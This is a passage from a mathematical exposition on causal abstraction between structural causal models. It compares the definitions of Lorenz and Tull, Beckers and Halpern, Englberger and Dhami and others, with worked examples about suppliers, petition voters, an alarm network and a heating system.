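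An **upward abstraction** consists of an alignment and a partial map ω from low-level queries to high-level ones. Every high-level query must be the image of at least one low-level query, and the consistency equation must hold wherever ω is defined. Upward abstractions suit concrete interventions, because several low-level interventions can have the same high-level description. For instance, ω sends both Do(X=supplier 1) and Do(X=supplier 2) to Do(X′=domestic).

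Lorenz and Tull prove in four steps that a downward abstraction yields an upward one when we plug fixed values into some of the input wires. Let Q be a high-level query with inputs X and Z, where we want to fix Z.

1. The downward abstraction gives τ_Y ∘ π(Q) = Q ∘ (τ_X ⊗ τ_Z).
2. Plug a low-level value s into the Z input on both sides. The left side is now the low-level answer for this value, followed by τ_Y.
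3. On the right side, τ_Z turns s into the high-level value τ(s), which is a single value because τ is a function. The right side is therefore τ_X followed by the high-level answer for τ(s).
4. Define ω to send the low-level query with value s to the high-level query with value τ(s). Since τ is surjective, every high-level value has a matching low-level one.

The converse also holds in FStoch. If the equation in step 3 holds for every value s, the two sides in step 1 agree on every column, so they are equal. In the supplier example, the single equation for Do(X) is therefore equivalent to three equations for concrete interventions.

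### Exact transformations

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in 2017. In Lorenz and Tull's version, each model comes with a set of allowed interventions. An exact transformation consists of a surjective function τ_in between the models' inputs, a surjective function τ_out between their outputs, and a partial map ω from the low-level interventions onto the high-level ones. Write L_σ for the low-level model's channel from inputs to outputs after an intervention σ, and H_ω(σ) for the corresponding high-level channel. The requirement is

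τ_out ∘ L_σ = H_ω(σ) ∘ τ_in

whenever ω(σ) is defined. This is an upward abstraction in which the queries have only two types of wire, one for all inputs together and one for all outputs together.

An exact transformation doesn't require each high-level variable to have its own separate set of low-level variables. Suppose a low-level model contains the balances of two bank accounts, and a high-level model contains their total and their difference. The total and the difference each depend on both accounts, so we can't assign a separate account to each. But setting both balances still corresponds to setting both the total and the difference, so an exact transformation can relate the models.

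An exact transformation guarantees that the two models agree only for the interventions in its chosen sets. In the supplier example with failure rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, we can fix the old contract and allow only the trivial intervention, which changes nothing. A high-level model with a domestic share of 0.8 and a domestic failure rate of 0.21 then gives an exact transformation. For instance, both models give a probability of 0.168 that a component is domestic and fails. But the high-level model would give the wrong answer for any intervention that chooses between suppliers 1 and 2.

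### Constructive abstraction

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined constructive abstraction in 2019. Lorenz and Tull state it with abstract Do-queries, which leave the wires of the intervened variables open. Their version has three requirements:

- The alignment assigns disjoint sets of low-level variables to different high-level variables.
- The variables assigned to the high-level inputs are exactly the low-level inputs.
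- For every set S of high-level variables that are not inputs, the consistency equation holds between Do(π(S)) and Do(S), with all high-level outputs included. Every high-level variable that is not an input must be an output.

Lorenz and Tull illustrate the definition with an example from Beckers and Halpern, which goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues. Ninety-nine people vote on a petition. Each vote Xᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and depends on two advertisements, A₁ and A₂, and on the voter's background Uᵢ. The variable T is the total number of yes votes. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the petition passes.

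| high-level variable | low-level variables | τ |
|---|---|---|
| the advertisements and all background variables | the same variables | leaves them unchanged |
| G₁ | X₁ to X₃₃ | adds the votes |
| G₂ | X₃₄ to X₆₆ | adds the votes |
| G₃ | X₆₇ to X₉₉ | adds the votes |
| T′ | T | gives 1 if T is above 49, and 0 otherwise |

Each of G₁, G₂ and G₃ ranges from 0 to 33. (Lorenz and Tull give the range as 1 to 33, but τ sends a group in which everyone votes no to 0.) The high-level mechanism for G₂ computes the 33 votes from the advertisements and the backgrounds and adds them up, and the mechanisms for G₁ and G₃ work the same way. The petition passes if G₁ + G₂ + G₃ is above 49.

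The consistency equation for an intervention on the first group compares Do(X₁, …, X₃₃) with Do(G₁).

1. **Run the low-level model.** The intervention deletes the mechanisms of the first 33 voters and makes their votes x₁, …, x₃₃ inputs. The other 66 people vote as usual, and T adds up all 99 votes.
2. **Translate the output.** The function τ gives g₁ = x₁ + … + x₃₃, the totals g₂ and g₃ for the other groups, and T′ = 1 if T is above 49.
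3. **Translate the input instead.** The high-level model receives g₁ = x₁ + … + x₃₃. Its mechanisms for G₂ and G₃ add up the same 66 votes as before, and it sets T′ = 1 if g₁ + g₂ + g₃ is above 49.
4. **Compare.** Since T = g₁ + g₂ + g₃, the two routes give the same outputs. The advertisements have the same values in both, because no vote influences them.

For example, suppose 16 people in the second group and 12 in the third vote yes. Forcing 20 yes votes in the first group gives a total of 48, and the petition fails, while forcing 22 gives 50, and it passes. It makes no difference which people in the first group vote yes.

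This single equation covers 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) ways of fixing the votes in the first group. These correspond to only 34 values of G₁, with more than 573 million of them corresponding to G₁ = 20. The whole definition requires 2⁶ = 64 such equations, because the high-level model has six non-input variables.

The abstraction would fail if voter 34 copied voter 1. Fixing 20 yes votes in the first group would then lead to different values of G₂ depending on whether voter 1 was among them. As with the two suppliers, τ would merge inputs that have different effects.

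The mechanisms in this example are deterministic, but the backgrounds are inputs, so we can feed any joint distribution of backgrounds into both sides of each equation. The abstraction therefore also holds when the votes are random. By contrast, the failure rate of 0.21 in the supplier example depends on one particular distribution. Beckers and Halpern warned that fine-tuned distributions on root variables can produce unwarranted abstractions of this kind. Lorenz and Tull argue that their definitions avoid the problem because one can intervene on any non-input variable.

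### Matching concrete interventions

Every constructive abstraction gives an upward abstraction between concrete interventions, in which ω sends Do(π(S)=s) to Do(S=τ(s)). It therefore also gives an exact transformation.

Beckers and Halpern originally worked with concrete interventions and used τ to decide which ones correspond. According to *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of their approach, the main criterion is that applying τ to all the low-level states compatible with the low-level intervention gives exactly the set of high-level states compatible with the high-level intervention.

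In the voting example, fixing all the votes in the first group so that 20 of them are yes meets this criterion. The other low-level variables can take any values, so the translated states are exactly those with G₁ = 20. Fixing only voter 1's vote to yes gives all states in which G₁ is between 1 and 33. No high-level do-intervention gives exactly these states, so ω is undefined for this low-level intervention.

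### Disjoint variables from the form of the queries

Lorenz and Tull prove that constructive abstractions are the same as downward abstractions between abstract Do-queries whose high-level inputs correspond exactly to the low-level inputs. The simple direction starts from a constructive abstraction and lets π send Do(S) to Do(π(S)). The definition of a constructive abstraction includes the equations for queries with all outputs, and discarding outputs on both sides gives the equations for queries with fewer outputs.

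In the other direction, the downward abstraction doesn't explicitly require different high-level variables to have disjoint sets of low-level variables. The requirement follows from the form of the queries:

1. Take the high-level query that opens every variable that is not an input. Each high-level variable is now an input of this query, exactly once.
2. The functor π must send it to a low-level query whose input list joins together the lists π(X) for all high-level variables X.
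3. A low-level Do-query never lists the same variable twice among its inputs. The lists π(X) therefore cannot overlap.

In the example of the two bank accounts, opening both the total and the difference would require a low-level query that lists each account twice, and no such Do-query exists.

Beckers and Halpern called an abstraction strong if it covers every high-level do-intervention. They conjectured something similar for their own definitions, roughly that a strong abstraction must divide the low-level variables into disjoint sets. Lorenz and Tull's theorem does not settle the conjecture, because the two sets of definitions differ in several ways.

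### Counterfactual abstraction

Two structural causal models can match on every intervention but differ on counterfactuals, as the two functions for Mary's headache showed. Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim therefore introduced a condition on counterfactual queries in 2024. Lorenz and Tull define counterfactual abstraction as the corresponding downward abstraction. A counterfactual query describes several worlds that share the same noise, each with its own intervention and outputs. Different high-level variables correspond to disjoint sets of low-level variables, but the definition doesn't align the noise variables.

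To see how this differs from constructive abstraction, suppose there are two brands of aspirin, A and B, and the noise is again the roll of a fair ten-sided die. A person gets a headache on rolls 1 to 5 without aspirin, on rolls 1 and 2 with brand A, and on rolls 9 and 10 with brand B. The high-level model merges the two brands into "aspirin".

If we only consider the probability tables, we can merge the two brands of aspirin, because the probability of a headache is 0.2 with either brand. The causal Bayesian network with one kind of aspirin is a constructive abstraction of the network with two. But queries about two worlds give different results.

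| treatment in world 1 | treatment in world 2 | probability of a headache in both |
|---|---|---|
| none | brand A | 0.2 |
| none | brand B | 0 |
| brand A | brand A | 0.2 |
| brand A | brand B | 0 |

The first two rows are the same query at the high level, so no structural model with a single kind of aspirin can match both.

If the high-level model uses the same treatment and the same noise in two worlds, it gives the same outcome in both with certainty. In a counterfactual abstraction, any two low-level treatments that τ merges must therefore have the same high-level effect for every noise value with positive probability, as the last two rows illustrate. Constructive abstraction only requires equal probabilities.

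If brand B instead causes headaches on rolls 1 and 2, the high-level model can merge the brands and use simpler noise. It needs only three kinds of people: those who get a headache with or without aspirin (probability 0.2), those who get one only without aspirin (0.3), and those who never get one (0.5).

Xia and Bareinboim's Q-τ consistency condition concerns a chosen list of concrete counterfactual queries. Lorenz and Tull show that it corresponds to an upward abstraction.

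| notion | queries | direction | sets of low-level variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact transformation | a chosen set of interventions | upward | no alignment of individual variables |
| constructive abstraction | all abstract Do-queries | downward | disjoint |
| counterfactual abstraction | interventions in several worlds with shared noise | downward | disjoint, except that noise has no alignment |

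### Composing abstractions

Abstractions compose. Suppose a middle model M abstracts a low-level model L through π and τ, and a high-level model H abstracts M through π′ and τ′. For a high-level query Q from X to Y, write Q_M = π′(Q) for its partner in the middle model and Q_L = π(Q_M) for its partner in the low-level model. Then

τ′ ∘ τ ∘ Q_L = τ′ ∘ Q_M ∘ τ = Q ∘ τ′ ∘ τ.

The first equality is the consistency equation between L and M, and the second is the one between M and H. The composite of two surjective functions is surjective, so it is a valid translation from L to H. This proves that downward abstractions compose.

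For upward abstractions, the composite map sends a low-level query Q_L to ω′(ω(Q_L)) whenever both steps are defined, and the same two equalities prove consistency. The composite must also reach every high-level query, and it does because ω and ω′ each reach every query in their target. For any high-level query, there is a middle query that ω′ sends to it, and a low-level query that ω sends to that middle query.

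For example, a third model of the petition could replace the three groups with a single variable G for the total number of yes votes, from 0 to 99. This model is a constructive abstraction of the model with three groups, where τ′ adds G₁, G₂ and G₃. The composite adds all 99 votes directly. The third model has four variables that are not inputs, so without the composition theorem we would have to check 2⁴ = 16 equations to show that it abstracts the model of individual voters.

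The two abstractions must agree on the queries of the middle model. If the model with three groups had matched the voters only for interventions on the advertisements, setting G in the third model might not have the right effect.

### How much the common definition proves

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction (Extended Abstract)*, write that research on causal abstraction lacks both a unified formalism and a consensus on when to use which definition. They claim to provide the formalism. The easiest way to assess that claim is to check which proofs become shorter.

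Rubenstein and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact transformations compose, and Beckers and Halpern later proved an analogous result for a stricter notion. The clearest gain here is that the two equalities above prove composition for every kind of query at once. Similarly, plugging in a value turns an abstract query into a concrete one, and this single step works for do-interventions, counterfactuals and the interchange interventions used on neural networks. The argument about disjoint variables is also substantive, because it derives a condition that earlier definitions had to assume.

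Other results mainly translate existing definitions into new notation. The proofs that exact transformations are upward abstractions, and that counterfactual abstractions are downward ones, consist almost entirely of comparing definitions. The basic idea is also older. In *Abstraction between structural causal models*, Zennaro (2022) reviewed earlier definitions and found that they all used a map that commutes, at least approximately, with interventions. The maps, terminology and mathematical background varied considerably, which is a reason to want a common definition.

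The translation changes some of the original definitions. Rubenstein and colleagues required ω to preserve the order of interventions, meaning that if one intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its image must extend the other's image too. Lorenz and Tull drop this requirement from exact transformations. They also require τ to be surjective, following an argument by Beckers and Halpern, and allow interventions other than do-interventions. Their equivalence results apply to these modified definitions.

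The connection to natural transformations is less direct for upward abstractions, because ω goes in the wrong direction and may be undefined for some queries. Lorenz and Tull solve this by introducing an intermediate model with one query for each low-level query on which ω is defined. The answer to each query is the high-level model's answer to its image under ω. The upward abstraction then becomes a pair of downward abstractions, one from the low-level model and one from the high-level model, with the intermediate model in the high-level role in both. In the second, corresponding queries have identical answers. This makes the statement "every abstraction is a natural transformation" precise, but it doesn't make any consistency equation easier to check.

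Although the queries form a category, Lorenz and Tull acknowledge that sets of interventions usually give few interesting composites apart from queries placed side by side. They add a separate operation for performing one intervention after another. A constructive abstraction preserves this operation, because opening S and then S′ corresponds to opening π(S) and then π(S′).

The general definition takes the set of queries as given, so it does not determine which notion of abstraction is appropriate. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* also defines abstraction by a natural transformation, but its functor acts on mechanisms, which gives a stronger condition than matching answers to queries.

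## Matching mechanisms as well as answers

A constructive abstraction requires two models to give matching results under every high-level do-intervention, but it doesn't require the high-level mechanisms to correspond to anything in particular inside the low-level model. A mechanism-level abstraction also requires each high-level box to correspond to a diagram of low-level boxes. For each high-level box separately, applying the low-level diagram and then τ must give the same result as applying τ and then the high-level box.

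Let c_X be the high-level mechanism for X, and let D_X be the corresponding low-level diagram. Its inputs are the low-level variables aligned with the parents of X, and its outputs are those aligned with X. The condition for each mechanism is

τ_X ∘ D_X = c_X ∘ τ_parents(X).

Second, replacing every box c_X in the high-level diagram for Do(S) with D_X must give the low-level diagram for Do(π(S)). This condition compares diagrams before we assign any probabilities.

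In the simplest case, which Lorenz and Tull call strict, τ changes nothing, and each high-level box expands into a low-level diagram. For example, the box for choosing a food expands into a deterministic function and an eight-sided die. One could also implement each mechanism of a causal model as a separate neural network.

### Merging and deleting nodes

In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Markus Englberger and Devendra Singh Dhami describe which high-level graphs one can obtain from a low-level graph in this way. They allow two operations, provided that the result has no cycles:

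- **Merging two nodes.** The merged node keeps all arrows into and out of either node.
- **Deleting a node.** Each parent of the deleted node gets an arrow to each of its children. This is only allowed if the node does not have arrows to two different children, so one cannot delete a common cause.

In the alarm network, burglary influences only the alarm, so we can delete the burglary node and average over burglaries in the alarm's table. The alarm then rings with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.365 during an earthquake and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 otherwise. The four remaining nodes are the earthquake (E), the alarm (A), the neighbour's call (N) and the radio report (R).

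```
  E ---> A ---> N
  |
  +----> R
```

The two operations have the following effects on this graph.

| operation | resulting graph | low-level diagram for the changed box |
|---|---|---|
| delete A | E → N and E → R | the alarm box followed by the neighbour's box |
| merge A and R | E → (A, R) → N | copy E, then the alarm box beside the radio box |
| merge A and R, then delete E | (A, R) → N | the earthquake box, a copy, then the alarm box beside the radio box |
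| merge E and N | not allowed, because A would be both a cause and an effect of the merged node | none |
| delete E | not allowed, because E influences both A and R | none |

After we delete A, the neighbour phones with probability 0.5 × 0.365 = 0.1825 during an earthquake and 0.045 otherwise. All interventions on the remaining variables have the same effects as before.

If we deleted E first, the diagrams for A and R would each need their own earthquake box, so the alarm and the radio would respond to separate earthquakes. The probability that the alarm rings and the radio reports an earthquake would then be 0.145 × 0.2 = 0.029 instead of the correct 0.2 × 0.365 = 0.073. Merging A and R first avoids this error because the earthquake box then belongs to only one high-level mechanism.

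These operations only change the graph. The functions τ can also merge values, and then the equation for a mechanism can fail. Suppose the merged variable (A, R) records only the number of warnings, which is 0, 1 or 2. An alarm without a radio report and a radio report without an alarm then have the same value, but the neighbour phones with probability 0.5 in one case and never in the other, so no high-level box for N satisfies the equation. If τ instead records only whether the alarm rings, every equation holds.

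### Englberger and Dhami's definition

Englberger and Dhami define a causal abstraction as a functor ι from the free Markov category of the high-level graph to that of the low-level graph, together with a natural transformation. The functor must embed the high-level diagrams that use each box at most once into the low-level diagrams with the same property. They argue that such an embedding exists exactly when merging and deleting nodes in the low-level graph can produce the high-level graph.

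The natural transformation τ goes from the low-level model, applied to the diagrams ι selects, to the high-level model. Its components must be deterministic. Since every diagram is built from boxes, checking naturality requires only one equation per high-level box.

Restricting each box to at most one use is meant to select the diagrams that represent interventions. Englberger and Dhami claim that for any sets of variables A and B there is exactly one such diagram from A to B, and that it represents P(B | do(A)).

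Their main theorem concerns causal Bayesian networks whose high-level variables correspond to disjoint sets of low-level variables. It states that their definition holds if and only if all interventional distributions agree:

P_L(τ(B) = b′ | do(A = a)) = P_H(B = b′ | do(A = τ(a)))

for all sets A and B of high-level variables, low-level values a and high-level values b′. According to this theorem, matching all the answers would be the same as matching all the mechanisms.

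One direction of the proof is simple. If τ slides past every box, it slides past every diagram, including the one for P(B | do(A)). For the other direction, Englberger and Dhami assume that all the distributions agree and let ι send each high-level diagram to its only possible low-level counterpart. This step relies on the claim that there is exactly one diagram for each pair of inputs and outputs.

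### Problems with using each box once

Lorenz and Tull show that this claim is false, even for the graph A → B. One diagram from A to B feeds the input into the box for B. Another discards the input, generates a new value of A from the box for A, and feeds that into the box for B. Both diagrams use each box at most once.

Only the first diagram represents an intervention on A. If A is a fair coin that B matches with probability 0.8, the first diagram makes B equal to 1 with probability 0.2 when the input is 0 and 0.8 when the input is 1. In the second diagram, the probability is 0.5 for either input.

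Composition also causes a problem, because composing two diagrams that each use a box once can give a diagram that uses it twice. For example, one diagram tosses a coin, and another keeps its input and tosses the same coin again. Each contains one coin box, so their composite contains two. Neither result is discarded, so the rules for Markov categories cannot remove either box. The diagrams that use each box at most once therefore do not form a category, although Englberger and Dhami treat them as one.

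Lorenz and Tull propose using network diagrams instead, in which a variable can't both be an input and have its own box. Each choice of inputs and outputs then has only one diagram, up to the rules for rewriting diagrams. Network diagrams don't form a category either. For example, one can generate B from the network A → B and then feed it into Do(B), which generates a fresh value of A. The result has two boxes for A. Lorenz and Tull therefore treat these diagrams as a list of queries. The functor still acts on the whole free category, and it must send each query's diagram to the diagram of the corresponding low-level query.

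With this correction, Englberger and Dhami's definition becomes mechanism-level abstraction, except that they don't require τ to be surjective. Matching mechanisms still imply matching answers, but the other half of their theorem, the converse, fails.

### A heating system with matching answers

Suppose the weather W is either cold or mild, and a building's heating controller sends a signal Z if and only if it is cold. The signal turns on both the boiler X and the pump Y. In the high-level model, which leaves out the signal, the boiler and the pump each come on if and only if it is cold.

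Every do-intervention on W, X and Y has the same effect in both models. For instance, switching off the boiler by hand doesn't affect the pump in either. All eight consistency equations hold, so the high-level model is a constructive abstraction.

Each high-level mechanism also corresponds to a low-level diagram. The boiler's mechanism is the controller box e followed by the boiler box c, and the pump's mechanism is e followed by the pump box d. But if we replace the high-level boxes with these diagrams, we get two controllers, as on the right, while the low-level model's own diagram, on the left, has only one.

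```
  X     Y              X     Y
  |     |              |     |
 [c]   [d]            [c]   [d]
  |     |              |     |
  +--o--+             [e]   [e]
     |                 |     |
    [e]                +--o--+
     |                    |
     W                    W
```

The two diagrams evaluate to the same function because the controller is deterministic, but they are distinct in the free Markov category. This is a concrete version of an example from Lorenz and Tull. It also conflicts with Englberger and Dhami's own rule for deleting nodes, since the signal is a common cause of X and Y.

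The difference starts to matter if the controller becomes unreliable. Suppose it fails to send the signal on 10% of cold occasions. In the low-level model, the boiler and the pump are then both on with probability 0.9 and both off with probability 0.1. A high-level model with the same arrows has to treat them as independent in cold weather, so both are on with probability 0.81, and exactly one is on with probability 0.18, which never happens in the real system.

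Answers can also match by numerical coincidence. Let Z be a fair coin and let X equal Z. A second fair coin decides whether Y equals Z or its opposite. X and Y are then independent fair coins, and forcing one has no effect on the other. A high-level model with two unconnected fair coins therefore gives the right answer to every query about X and Y. But if the second coin is biased so that Y equals Z with probability 0.9, X and Y agree 90% of the time, while the high-level model still predicts 50%.

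### A test for the alignment

Lorenz and Tull prove a theorem that determines when a constructive abstraction extends to the mechanisms. For each high-level variable X, they define a set α(X) of low-level variables, which consists of π(X) and every variable with a directed path to π(X) that avoids the variables aligned with X's parents. Building the low-level diagram for X requires the boxes for the variables in α(X).

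In the heating system, α(X) = {X, Z} and α(Y) = {Y, Z}. The two sets overlap because both diagrams need the controller.

The theorem uses three conditions on the alignment:

- It is **simple** if α(X) never contains a low-level variable aligned with a different high-level variable.
- It is **extra-simple** if α(X) and α(Y) are disjoint for any two different high-level variables.
- It is **full** if every low-level variable aligned with a non-input parent of X has a directed path to π(X).

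The right condition depends on which rules one allows for rewriting diagrams. In a Cartesian category, every box commutes with copying, so Cartesian categories suit only deterministic models.

| type of diagram | condition | heating system | alarm graph with A and R merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| free cd-category | extra-simple and full | fails | fails |
| free Markov category | extra-simple | fails | holds |
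| free Cartesian category | simple | holds | does not apply, since the boxes are random |

The alarm graph fails the fullness condition because the radio report has no path to the neighbour. If we ask only about the phone call, the box for the merged variable still contains the radio box, with its output discarded. We can delete the radio box in a Markov category but not in a cd-category.

The main idea of the proof is to find the mechanisms among the queries:

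1. Take the high-level query that opens all of X's parents that are not already inputs, and asks only for X. Its diagram reduces to the box c_X, with discards on any unused inputs.
2. The corresponding low-level query opens the aligned variables and asks for π(X). Its diagram contains exactly the boxes for α(X), and this determines D_X.
3. The consistency equation for this query is then the equation for the mechanism c_X.
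4. If a low-level variable belongs to both α(X) and α(Y), its box appears in both D_X and D_Y. Combining these diagrams gives two copies of the box, where the low-level model has only one. In a Markov category, this is allowed only if the sets are disjoint.

A mechanism-level abstraction therefore requires no more numerical agreement than a constructive abstraction does. Its extra condition concerns only the low-level graph and the choice of aligned variables. There is also at most one way to assign low-level diagrams to the high-level mechanisms.

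The theorem can save work in checking a constructive abstraction. The petition model with three groups of voters has an extra-simple alignment, and each of its six mechanisms satisfies its own equation, so all 64 equations for do-interventions follow.

For free Markov categories, Lorenz and Tull simplify the condition further. If the functor sends inputs to inputs, non-inputs to non-inputs, and outputs to outputs, one only needs to check that it sends the diagram of the whole high-level model to a network diagram. This characterises mechanism-level abstractions without mentioning interventions.

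An alignment can also fail because it includes too many variables. Suppose a high-level model contains only burglary, earthquake and alarm, and we align its burglary variable with both B and R, but τ ignores the radio report. All the answers match, because the report has no effect on anything that τ keeps. But the radio box needs an earthquake as input, while the high-level burglary box has no inputs. The low-level diagram for the burglary box would have to generate a separate earthquake, which would not respond to interventions on the real one. The alignment is not even simple, since α of the high-level burglary variable contains E. Removing R from the alignment solves the problem.

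### Do-calculus on a merged graph

Merging nodes is useful when the low-level graph is only partly known. Suppose smoking causes cancer through three measured kinds of lung damage, T₁, T₂ and T₃, and nobody knows which of them influence one another. We can merge them into a single node T. If smoking affects cancer only through T, and the hidden factor has no direct effect on any part of T, we get the same graph as in the earlier smoking example. The front-door formula then applies, with T in place of tar. If every combination of values has positive probability, the formula is correct for any acyclic arrangement of arrows between T₁, T₂ and T₃.

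Tara Anand and colleagues proved in 2023 that all three rules of Pearl's do-calculus remain valid when one groups variables in this way, even with hidden common causes. Englberger and Dhami extend the result to graphs in which one also deletes nodes. Any conclusion the rules give for the high-level graph also holds for the low-level distribution.

The proof uses the disconnection test for conditional independence. Each rule applies if certain variables are separated in a graph after some arrows are removed. The functor replaces each box with a low-level diagram without connecting separate pieces, so the variables are also separated in the low-level graph, where Pearl's rules are known to hold. The proof relies on the functor, but not on the false claim that each choice of inputs and outputs has only one diagram.

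The converse does not hold, because merging can hide information needed to identify an effect. If we merge smoking and tar in the original example, the hidden factor influences both the merged node and cancer. The merged node also influences cancer directly, so we cannot identify its effect from the merged graph, although we can identify the joint effect of smoking and tar from the original one.

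The theorem covers merges that keep all of the variables' values. If one replaces the three kinds of damage with a single damage score, one also has to check that τ commutes with the mechanisms. Englberger and Dhami prove the theorem for causal Bayesian networks and leave other Markov categories to future work.

### When to require matching mechanisms

A constructive abstraction is enough to predict what happens when someone forces high-level variables to take certain values. The high-level heating model predicts all such outcomes correctly as long as the controller works.

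It is important to match mechanisms when low-level mechanisms may change. If the alignment is extra-simple, each low-level box belongs to at most one high-level mechanism, so a fault in one low-level component affects at most one high-level mechanism. In the alarm graph with A deleted, for example, a fault that silences the alarm on half the occasions when it should ring changes only the neighbour's table, from 0.1825 and 0.045 to 0.09125 and 0.0225. In the heating system, by contrast, a faulty controller changes the behaviour of both the boiler and the pump and creates a correlation that the high-level graph can't represent.

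The stronger relation is also useful when the probability tables are rough estimates. If τ leaves all values unchanged, an extra-simple alignment gives a valid abstraction for every choice of low-level tables, since one can calculate each high-level table from its low-level diagram. If τ merges values, one has to check each time the tables change that the merged values still have the same effect. For example, domestic suppliers with equal failure rates may have different rates after a change.

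For exact functions, requiring an extra-simple alignment can be too strict. It rules out the heating model, even though running a deterministic controller twice does no harm. Lorenz and Tull consider the weaker condition, a simple alignment, more natural for deterministic models such as neural networks. They leave open whether all the constructive abstractions people use in practice meet this weaker condition.

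## The direction of the map between levels

In every definition of abstraction so far, a function τ translates low-level values into high-level ones. Lorenz and Tull's terms "downward" and "upward" refer only to the map between queries. One can also define an abstraction by a map that generates a low-level value from a high-level one. The direction of the map between values determines which low-level values a model may merge.

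### Two reasons to merge values

Suppose a campaign either airs an advertisement A or does not. Two people then vote independently, each voting yes with probability 0.3 without the advertisement and 0.6 with it. Their votes X₁ and X₂ influence a later variable Y. The high-level model keeps only the number of yes votes, T, so it merges the two outcomes in which exactly one person votes yes.

| votes (X₁, X₂) | T | without the advertisement | with the advertisement |
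|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami ask when a chain of three variables is still a chain after one merges some of their values. In this example, the advertisement must give no further information about Y once we know T. To predict Y from T and A, we average over the votes x that add up to T:

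P(y | T, a) = Σ_x P(y | x) · P(x | T, a).

Leaving aside numerical coincidences, there are two ways for the result not to depend on a:

- **The merged votes have the same effect.** P(y | x) is then the same for every x with the same total. For example, if Y is 1 only when both people vote yes, (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give Y = 0. This is the usual condition for τ, which maps from low to high.
- **The merged votes respond to the advertisement in the same way.** P(x | T, a) is then the same for every a. Given one yes vote, each person is equally likely to have cast it, since 0.21/0.42 and 0.24/0.48 are both 0.5.

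### Generating low-level values from high-level ones

Englberger and Dhami turn the second condition into a definition by reversing the natural transformation. It now consists of channels ε from high-level values to low-level ones. In the example, ε sends T = 0 to (0, 0) and T = 2 to (1, 1), and sends T = 1 to (0, 1) or (1, 0) with probability 1/2 each. Applying ε and then τ must give back the original high-level value. If c_X is the high-level mechanism for X and D_X is the corresponding low-level diagram, the condition is

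ε_X ∘ c_X = D_X ∘ ε_parents(X).

For the votes, the high-level table gives T = 1 a probability of 0.42 without the advertisement and 0.48 with it. The channel ε splits these into 0.21 + 0.21 and 0.24 + 0.24, which match the low-level table.

Englberger and Dhami call this an effect-focused abstraction, because it merges values according to how they behave as effects of their parents. T is a sufficient statistic. A summary of data is sufficient for an unknown parameter if the full data contain no more information about the parameter than the summary does. For instance, the number of heads in a series of independent tosses is sufficient for the coin's bias. Here, the variable's parents correspond to the parameter.

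One condition can hold when the other fails. In the earlier supplier example, no map from low to high could merge two domestic suppliers with different failure rates. A map from high to low could merge them if the purchase ratio between them were the same under both contracts, but the new contract reverses it.

### Voters with different leanings

The voting example is a small version of one with 100 voters and two advertisements, which Englberger and Dhami adapt from Beckers and Halpern. One can group voters who have the same probability of voting yes, but Englberger and Dhami point out that this condition is stricter than necessary, because voters with different initial leanings may still respond to the advertisements in the same way.

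For independent voters, the right measure of the response is the odds of voting yes, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of voting yes. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by 3.5, from 3/7 to 1.5. If voter 2 instead starts at 0.6, multiplying the odds by 3.5 raises them from 1.5 to 5.25, which is a probability of 0.84.

| | only voter 1 votes yes | only voter 2 votes yes | chance that a single yes vote came from voter 1 |
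|---|---|---|---|
| without the advertisement | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 2/9 |
| with the advertisement | 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 | 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.336 | 2/9 |

The chance is the same in both rows, so the total is still sufficient, although ε now chooses voter 1 with probability 2/9 instead of 1/2.

The same holds for any number of voters. If voter i has odds oᵢ and the advertisement multiplies everyone's odds by k, the probability of the votes x₁, …, xₙ is

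C · k^(x₁ + … + xₙ) · o₁^x₁ · … · oₙ^xₙ,

where C does not depend on the votes. All combinations with the same total have the same power of k, so it cancels when we condition on the total. Multiplying odds by k adds log k to their logarithm, so the condition is that the advertisement shifts all log-odds equally.

Adding the same number of percentage points to each voter's probability of voting yes is not enough to keep the chance that a single yes vote came from voter 1 the same. If the advertisement raises voter 1's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 and voter 2's from 0.6 to 0.9, that chance falls from 2/9 to 0.06/0.42 = 1/7.

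### A variable that depends on only one voter

In the earlier example of two voters with equal probabilities, suppose voter 1 puts up a poster exactly when she votes yes, so Y = X₁. Merging from low to high fails, because (1, 0) always leads to a poster and (0, 1) never does.

The equation for Y's mechanism still holds when the map goes from the high level to the low level. In the high-level table, the probability of a poster is 0, 1/2 or 1 when the total is 0, 1 or 2, respectively. This gives the correct overall probability of a poster both without the advertisement (0.42/2 + 0.09 = 0.3) and with it (0.48/2 + 0.36 = 0.6).

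However, the high-level model loses the connection between the poster and the individual votes. If we generate T and Y and then use ε to fill in the votes, the poster contradicts voter 1's vote half the time when T = 1. The overall probability of a contradiction is 0.21 without the advertisement and 0.24 with it, compared with zero in the low-level model.

Errors can also appear among the high-level variables. Suppose voter 1 also wears a badge Z exactly when she votes yes, so the poster and the badge always agree in the low-level model. A high-level model with arrows from T to Y and from T to Z generates them separately, so they disagree with probability 0.21 or 0.24.

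These errors occur because ε is random and so doesn't commute with copying. Unlike with τ, satisfying the equation for every mechanism doesn't guarantee that larger diagrams match. Englberger and Dhami's definition uses a natural transformation, which must also commute with copying, so taken literally it rules out their own voting example. One can keep the example by requiring the equation only for mechanisms, but then one has to check joint distributions separately.

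### Using maps in both directions

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, combine the two directions. A measurement function τ translates low-level values into high-level ones, and an intervention kernel ε specifies how someone carries out each high-level intervention at the low level. For every set S of high-level variables, an exact match requires

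Do(S)_H = τ ∘ Do(π(S))_L ∘ ε_S.

On the right, ε gives a low-level intervention, the low-level model computes the result, and τ translates that result. Rischel and Weichwald mainly study how far the two sides can differ, which a later section covers.

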